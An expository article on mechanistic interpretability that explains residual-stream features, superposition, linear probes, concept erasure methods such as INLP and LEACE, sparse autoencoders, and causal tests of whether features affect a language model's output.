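# Causal and correlational features in language model activations: finding, reading and steering sparse subspaces

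## What it means for a model to use a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, the network computes large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who can run the network can record. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the output.

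Activations contain far more information than any single behaviour needs, so they can encode information that the model does not use to produce its answer. For example, a researcher may be able to read from them whether a statement is true, or how deeply a clause is nested, even when that information has no effect on the answer. Researchers read concepts from activations by training simple classifiers called probes. Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems.

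### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector h with d entries for each token position, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little beyond the token's identity. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

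A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector, the stream after layer ℓ is

hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to ℓ.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The inner product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

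Adding a vector v at layer q also changes the later terms in this sum, so the final result does not simply shift by v, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out. Every later layer receives a different input and computes a different update through nonlinear functions. Attention at later positions changes too. The only sure way to learn what a change does is to make it and run the rest of the network.

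### Features as directions

The architecture doesn't give the individual entries of the residual stream any special role. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the entries but leave the model otherwise the same. So researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the amount of it in an activation h is the inner product v·h, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

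*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the linear representation hypothesis that links a concept to a direction in two ways. An activation's inner product with the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding multiples of the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The first claim can be true without the second. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and it has known exceptions, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces.

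How many features fit? A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, which seems to cap the number at d. But the cap applies only if the directions must not overlap at all. Suppose an activation is a sum of features φᵢ with strengths aᵢ. Reading feature j gives

φⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(φᵢ·φⱼ), with i running over the other features.

The sum on the right is interference. It is small if the directions are nearly orthogonal, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It is also small if the features are sparse, meaning that most of the aᵢ are zero on any given input. Under the superposition hypothesis, models rely on near-orthogonality and sparsity to store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping directions.

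In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

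The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an inner product of 0.31, while those two steps apart have an inner product of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, its readout is 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves only the active feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, but the inactive feature between them has a readout of 0.62, so the same subtraction and ReLU leave only the inactive feature.

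*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), an analysis of the same kind of toy model, counts the features that the network represents at all and finds a middle regime between no overlap and full storage. The represented features can stay orthogonal as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions. Beyond that number they must overlap, and the network may still leave out some features before it represents all of them.

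Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Individual neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition predicts, but Barez and colleagues note that this can also happen when features do not outnumber neurons.

### Subspaces and sparse sets

A linear subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions, with any coefficients. Adding two points in the subspace, or multiplying one by any number, including a negative one, gives another point in the subspace. Lines and planes through the origin are examples. Projecting an activation onto a subspace takes a single matrix multiplication.

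The alternative is the set of points that can be built from a large collection of directions using only a few at a time. If only one of the five pentagon directions is allowed at a time, with a nonnegative coefficient, the set is five rays. Adding nonzero points from two neighbouring rays gives a point on none of the five rays, so the set is not a subspace, even though the five directions span the whole plane. In a higher-dimensional space, allowing two directions at a time gives a collection of flat wedges, and allowing k gives a union of k-dimensional cones.

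If a set of directions spans the entire space, every activation lies in its span, so finding a particular activation there is uninformative. Requiring an activation to be close to a combination of only 10 or 25 of those directions does restrict where it can be. Such a combination is harder to compute because one has to search for which directions to use. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations, rely on sparse combinations like these. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also uses them to define its J-space, with one direction per vocabulary token, found with a method called the Jacobian lens.

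### Four ways to intervene

A researcher can test whether the output depends on a direction by pausing the forward pass at some layer and token position, altering h, and running the remaining layers.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction:

h ← h − (v·h)v, for v of length 1.

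To remove several orthonormal directions from an activation h at once, researchers make them the columns of a matrix V and replace h with h − VVᵀh. This sets the activation's coordinates along those directions to zero. Zero is an unusual value for a coordinate that is normally around 5, so researchers often substitute its average instead.

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the model on both, then replaces part of the base activation with the corresponding part from the source:

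h(b) ← h(b) + VVᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

Everything outside the span of V stays as it was on the base input. The intervention is more than a disturbance because the researcher can predict its result. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the researcher writes down a hypothesised algorithm, swaps the value of one of its variables between two inputs, and notes the answer the algorithm would now give. The researcher then swaps the aligned part of the language model's activation. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the model gives the same answer as the algorithm.

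Clamping holds chosen coordinates at the values they had in an unmodified run. The researcher records c = Vᵀh on the untouched pass, changes something elsewhere, and at the chosen places applies

h ← h + V(c − Vᵀh).

If the change elsewhere loses its effect under the clamp, the effect must have travelled through the clamped coordinates.

### Two correlated coordinates

A model small enough to check by hand shows what these operations can tell apart. Let an activation have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Across inputs each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The output is

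y = 2·x₁.

x₂ predicts the output y well. Its sign matches the sign of y with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π, or about 86%, and it accounts for 81% of the variance of y. But deleting x₂ or adding α to it doesn't change y on any input, whereas deleting x₁ sets y to zero and adding α to x₁ raises y by 2α. In an interchange between a base input with coordinates (1.0, 0.8) and a source with (−0.5, −0.7), replacing the base's x₁ with the source's changes y from 2 to −1, the source's own output, while replacing only x₂ leaves y at 2.

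So x₂ is a correlational feature for this output because its value tracks y, whether or not y depends on it. x₁ also tracks y, but it is a causal feature as well, because intervening on it changes y. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Much of the literature calls a direction a feature if it predicts a concept, without requiring causal relevance.

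The correlation can come from a common cause. Suppose an earlier layer holds a quantity u, and later layers copy u into x₁ and write 0.9u plus independent noise into x₂. Raising u by 1 raises y by 2. Clamping x₁ removes this rise, while clamping x₂ leaves it unchanged, because u affects y only through x₁.

A classifier trained on both coordinates to predict y would put all its weight on x₁ and make no mistake here. The task is harder for real probes because they are trained on thousands of correlated coordinates, and their labels usually describe the input, such as whether a statement is true, rather than what the model will do with it.

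Trained networks also contain features like x₂. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to complete strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes recovered the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

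The split is less clean in a model of ordinary size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 features favoured by the probe alone and 1% for 16 random features. The features favoured by the probe alone still had some effect, so even here "merely correlational" is a matter of degree.

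A probe can also recover information that the model fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a linear probe could identify where researchers had perturbed a model's activations, even on trials where the model gave the wrong location when asked.

### Causal for which behaviour, on which inputs, under which change

Calling x₁ causal without qualification leaves out three things, and each can reverse the verdict.

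Whether a feature is causal depends on the behaviour in question. If the toy model had a second output, z = x₂, then x₂ would be causal for z but still have no effect on y. In practice the choice is often subtler, because one behaviour can be measured in several ways. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied sentences of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes with the other name. Ablating 15 features that each responded to a particular name cut the average lead of the right name over the wrong one from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, but the right name still scored higher on 98% of prompts. The features therefore affected the size of the lead but barely changed which name scored higher. Redundancy can produce the same pattern, because deleting one copy of some information may leave the answer intact if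 later layers can use another.

Whether a feature counts as used also depends on the set of inputs. A model might compute y from x₁ in English text and from x₂ in French, so a test on English alone would miss the model's use of x₂. Munigety found a milder case by rewording the prompts to say that it was Tom "who handed" the book over. The name features still responded almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of ablating one of them fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42.

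Last is the intervention itself. Change the toy output to

y = 2·x₁ + 10·max(0, x₂ − 4).

On ordinary inputs, x₂ exceeds 4 about 3 times in 100,000, so ablating it has almost no effect. Steering it by adding 6 raises y by about 20 on average. Both results are correct, but steering pushes x₂ outside its natural range (the values it takes on unmodified inputs), and a large response there is poor evidence about how the model computes its usual answers.

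Interchange avoids part of this problem because each swapped coordinate takes a value it had on a real input, but the combination of values can still be unusual. In the swap above, the base input ended up with x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, and that x₂ is nearly three standard deviations above its expected value given x₁.

A direction can also pass a test when only part of it affects the output. In the toy model, subtracting the mean activation for negative y from the mean for positive y gives a vector along (1, 0.9). Steering along this vector changes the original output, y = 2·x₁, because the vector has a component along x₁. But 45% of its squared length lies along x₂, which has no effect on y.

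Where the intervention is made also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the depth and distance directions from the residual stream did little damage. When they intervened instead on the queries and keys, the vectors that are compared to determine where attention goes, they found that these directions did take part in that computation.

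## Linear probes and what happens when their findings are removed

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, records the activation h at one layer for each, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from h. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

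Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the researcher then measures accuracy on inputs not used in training. The vector w is the probe's direction. Another method, which takes less computation, uses the difference between the mean activations of the two classes as the direction. The two methods can give different directions. In the toy model with two correlated coordinates, the difference of means gives weight to x₂ and the classifier does not.

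A sparse probe uses only k entries of the activation. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues applied sparse probes to the neurons inside MLP layers. Each of these neurons passes through its own nonlinearity, so a single neuron is more likely to be meaningful than a single entry of the residual stream. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so they kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the classes, trained a probe on them, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated the last two steps until k remained.

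Linear probing of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, found single neurons that respond almost exclusively to French text or to code in the Go programming language. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The label may also be ambiguous. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe trained to distinguish politicians from people with other jobs may pick up anything political, while one trained to distinguish them from random words may pick up anything about people. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured this kind of confusion by generating sentences with a chosen correlation between two concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter. Probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B kept tracking the right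 concept up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond it.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with labels that have no linguistic meaning. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as

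selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, an early network that represents words in context, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was about 5 points lower on the first, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

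That explanation points to a weakness in the selectivity score. Activations encode which word is present, so accuracy on random word tags depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example of this, a probe that scored 74% on the control task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but a separate test reversed the ranking.

A control is more informative if it tests for a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching a hidden state from the model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the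 same position. All 50 main probes have a higher AUROC than this control, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure. The average difference is 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

Passing such a control is evidence that the information is in the activations, but the model may still not use it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks models whether one thing causes another, then repeats the question with cause and effect reversed. A linear probe can recover the causal direction from hidden states even when the model's yes-or-no answer does not express it.

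### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing that property should make the model worse. The first difficulty is removing it, because deleting a probe's direction may leave other directions that carry the same information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this through iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
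2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which means setting their components along its weight vectors to zero. The classifier now gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP on BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They removed one grammatical property at a time from its 768-dimensional final-layer vectors, then passed the result to the layer that predicts words. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

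| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
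| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy barely predicted how much damage each removal would do, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value (p = 0.87). This is limited evidence, because there are only six properties and INLP removed very different numbers of directions for each. The more directions it removed for a property, the more word accuracy fell, without exception. Elazar and colleagues warn against using the results to rank properties by importance.

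Phrase boundaries are a more convincing example. Probes detected them far more accurately than chance, yet removing them from the final layer did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, accuracy fell somewhat, so BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers.

In a second control, they gave the removed labels back as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%, evidently because removing 738 directions had also destroyed other information.

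Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and got a different result from the random control. INLP needed more rounds this time. For fine part of speech, it left word accuracy at 14.6%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 4.9%. Random removal also did more damage than INLP for dependency labels, so only coarse part of speech still passed the test.

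### Erasing a concept in one step

*LEACE* (2023) avoids the long series of projections. It proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and a convex loss is at least as large on average as it is at the average output. Replacing the predictor with its constant output at the shared mean therefore does not increase the expected loss.

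So it is enough to make the means equal. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. Let μ be the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix (assumed invertible), and δ the difference between the class means. For a concept with two classes, the general formula reduces to

h ← h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, which accounts for correlations between coordinates, and the subtraction moves the activation along δ. Mean projection is simpler still, removing the component along δ by orthogonal projection. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

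Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that removing the property did more damage than removing random directions in all three cases, whichever method they used. The size of the effect differed greatly between the methods. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's word accuracy by 85 points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE. Most of the drop with INLP therefore came from damage to other information, although removing the labels does seem to do some harm itself.

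LEACE changes activations little enough to be used at every layer of a large model. The paper's procedure starts at the first layer and fits each eraser on activations already altered by the earlier erasers. Removing part of speech from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so using that eraser alone would have greatly overstated the effect of removing part of speech.

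### Removing too much, or too little

Random directions control for how much a researcher removes. They don't control for what else is correlated with the concept.

Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase the sign of x₂ in the toy model, where the output is 2·x₁. The class means differ along (0.9, 1), and the formula turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − 0.9x₂, 0). The variance of the output falls from 4 to 0.76, even though the model never used x₂. LEACE has worked correctly, because x₁ also carries information about the sign of x₂, and hiding that sign from every linear classifier requires altering x₁. In a space with thousands of dimensions, erasing a random direction as a control would barely change x₁, so the experiment would pass its control and still support the wrong conclusion that the model uses x₂.

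Removing a concept with a probe can alter task features even when the concept has its own coordinates that predict it perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a maximum-margin probe (one that separates the classes by the widest possible gap) will put weight on task features if those features help separate the hardest examples. Suppose the sign of the first coordinate determines the model's answer, the second coordinate encodes the concept, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction turns the activation (0.5, 2.0) into (−0.64, 0.48). The first coordinate has changed sign, so the model's answer changes even though the model never used the concept.

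Erasure can also leave some of the information behind. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors and reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the resulting vectors still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might use what the linear classifier misses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the class means are equal, a linear score can still be informative when judged by how it ranks pairs of inputs.

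Many experiments remove far less than this, deleting only the probe's own direction. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that the result is weak evidence about whether the model needs the information. Suppose an activation holds two copies of a quantity, (q, q), and the probe reads only the first. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly, and the model may have depended on either copy.

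Jiang checked this in small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network must determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe matched the original probe's accuracy in every case checked. On parity and a task about composing permutations, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. INLP reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by under 4%. A researcher who deleted only one direction would have concluded that the networks did not use the information.

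One training run was an exception. After INLP removed 23 directions, linear probes could no longer detect parity, yet the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear trace of parity or information from elsewhere.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Removing 256 directions reduced their accuracy above chance by 71% and 89%, respectively, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The erasures were mostly incomplete at this size, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if INLP did not also remove correlated information that the models needed, and the random control cannot show whether it did.

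### Probes on larger models

Tiwari and colleagues' study of a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct shows that much can depend on how a researcher interprets a probe. Ablating the sparse-autoencoder features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its readout by 24%. Ablating the features that also ranked high for the model's answer shifted the readout by only 5% but flipped more answers.

The first ranking was based only on how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, but a well-aligned feature can contribute little if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered activity, ablating the 16 selected features flipped 17.6% of answers, up from 6.1%. So the probe helped locate features that affect the output, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them. The flips did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, with the model instructed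 to deceive, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a less favourable result for Minerva-7B on prompts where the model suppresses a true answer. A probe for falsehood reached 77% accuracy about a third of the way through the network. Removing the probe's direction across a band of later layers restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts, while removing a direction tied to the false answer's token restored it in 11. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because it was only about 61% accurate in those layers, whereas the token direction is defined by its connection to the output.

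## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of features that affect the output

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. An SAE is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild the language model's recorded activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then work out what each direction represents and test whether it affects the output.

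### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation h with d entries into m feature activations, where m is larger than d:

f = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc).

The function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction dᵢ, usually of length 1, by its feature activation and adds the results:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ fᵢdᵢ, with i running from 1 to m.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring the reconstruction ĥ close to h. A rule must also keep f sparse, because with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many dense combinations reconstruct h exactly. Three such rules are common.

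The L1 design uses a ReLU for σ and adds a penalty on the total activation:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The penalty also shrinks the features that stay active. If h contains a single feature of strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Any feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero.

TopK, as used in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), applies a ReLU and then keeps only the k largest entries. It needs no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage, but it uses the same number of features for simple and complicated inputs. JumpReLU, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents as a way to make features behave more like on-off switches, gives each feature a threshold θᵢ. It leaves entries above their thresholds unchanged and sets those below to zero, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

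### Labelling and steering a feature

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but not named. To label one, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of text and reads the passages where the feature is most active. A label based only on these passages is correlational, because they indicate when the feature fires but not what it does to the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also ablated the feature and looked at the tokens whose log-probabilities changed most, which indicate its effect on the output.

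Steering uses the decoder direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied

h ← h + γ · fᵢᵐᵃˣ · dᵢ,

where fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the feature's highest activation on a chosen set of texts. Mueller and colleagues instead set the feature to α times its maximum, decoded, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to adding (α · fᵢᵐᵃˣ − fᵢ)dᵢ to h. For the same multiple, the two methods differ only when the feature is already active.

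### What the training objective leaves out

The loss measures the difference between h and ĥ and has no term for the layers that use h. In the toy model where the output is 2·x₁, the coordinates x₁ and x₂ have the same variance, so reconstructing x₂ reduces an SAE's loss as much as reconstructing x₁. If x₂ were ten times larger and still had no effect on the output, a given percentage error in x₂ would add a hundred times as much to the loss as the same percentage error in x₁.

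Real activations can be even more lopsided. Many language models have massive activations, a few unusually large values at certain token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The other directions held only about 0.1% of the total variance, so missing a third of their variance barely lowered the total explained.

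Sparsity adds a bias of its own. Ma and colleagues considered a behaviour that always comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait" in written reasoning, but otherwise varies across many dimensions. They modelled the activation as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the cue's direction and g is random, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly these k directions, all at right angles. The L1 penalty then reduces every coordinate by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero.

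When a = b = 1, k − 1 = 100 and λ = 0.6, the cue and the varying part have the same expected squared length. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below the cut-off of 0.3. By Ma and colleagues' bound, less than 0.3% of the varying part's squared length survives, compared with 49% of the cue's. The model is deliberately simple, but it explains how a feature can separate reasoning from other text by detecting a word that tends to accompany reasoning.

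In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found features that tracked a meaningful quantity but had no visible effect on the output. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages, one of them made up of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first. An SAE feature fired exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, changing it should have changed the number of expressions that followed. They clamped it to zero, to its largest absolute value and to the negative of that value. In the four examples they list, the model still generated the 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions that the sequences required. Clamping a feature for adjectives in a small fragment of English also had no effect.

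### Estimating each feature's effect

Finding the features that affect the output requires intervening on them, but a dictionary can have far too many features to test one by one. Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effects of all the features together.

They start with two inputs, such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (patch), and a metric m, here log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m from an interchange intervention on it, with the clean input as the base and the patch input as the source:

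IE = m(clean, with fᵢ set to fᵢ(patch)) − m(clean).

Let F(f) be the metric as a function of this one feature's value, with everything else entering that layer held at its clean value. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(fᵢ(patch)) ≈ F(fᵢ(clean)) + F′(fᵢ(clean)) · [fᵢ(patch) − fᵢ(clean)].

Raising fᵢ by 1 moves the activation h by dᵢ, so by the chain rule F′ is dᵢ·∇ₕm, the slope of the metric along the decoder direction. Subtracting the clean value leaves

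IE ≈ [fᵢ(patch) − fᵢ(clean)] · (dᵢ·∇ₕm).

The first factor measures how differently the feature fires on the two inputs, and the second measures how sensitive the output is to the feature's direction. A feature with a large first factor and a second factor near zero is correlational for this behaviour. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every feature in the model. When there is only one input, researchers instead estimate the effect of setting the feature to zero, as −fᵢ · (dᵢ·∇ₕm).

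The approximation fails where the slope changes between the two values. Suppose the metric is max(0, f − 4), with f = 3 on the clean input and 6 on the patch input. The slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the true effect is 2. Marks and colleagues therefore use a version that averages the slope over ten points between the two values. Here seven of the ten points lie above 4, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. They found the simple version accurate in Pythia-70M except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated effects.

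The SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so Marks and colleagues write

h = ĥ + ε,

where ε is whatever the reconstruction missed, and treat ε as one more component of the model. Keeping ε means that inserting the SAE changes nothing until someone intervenes. It also gives the unexplained part an effect of its own, which researchers can measure and report. In these SAEs the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

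A sparse feature circuit consists of the features and error terms whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, along with the strongest connections between them. To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything averaged. They tried this on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like", measuring from layer 2 onwards. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison flatters the features, because each error term counts as one node but contains a whole vector. The reverse test avoids this problem. Ablating only a few features wiped out the model's performance even with all the error terms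 left in place, whereas the same result took hundreds of neurons.

### Removing gender from a classifier with SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these circuits to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong signal. They trained it on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. Nothing in the labels distinguished profession from gender. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

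1. Find the circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

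| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

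Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with the balanced labels, and better for the worst group. The neurons were too hard to interpret for anyone to judge in the same way. Retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data.

This is good evidence that the labels reflected something about the features' effects, since the people reading them had to predict which ablations would help. However, it comes from one small model. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that does not require knowing the unwanted signal beforehand, but they built the test around gender themselves, so it remains unclear whether a reader would notice a signal that nobody expected.

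### Features that fire and features that matter

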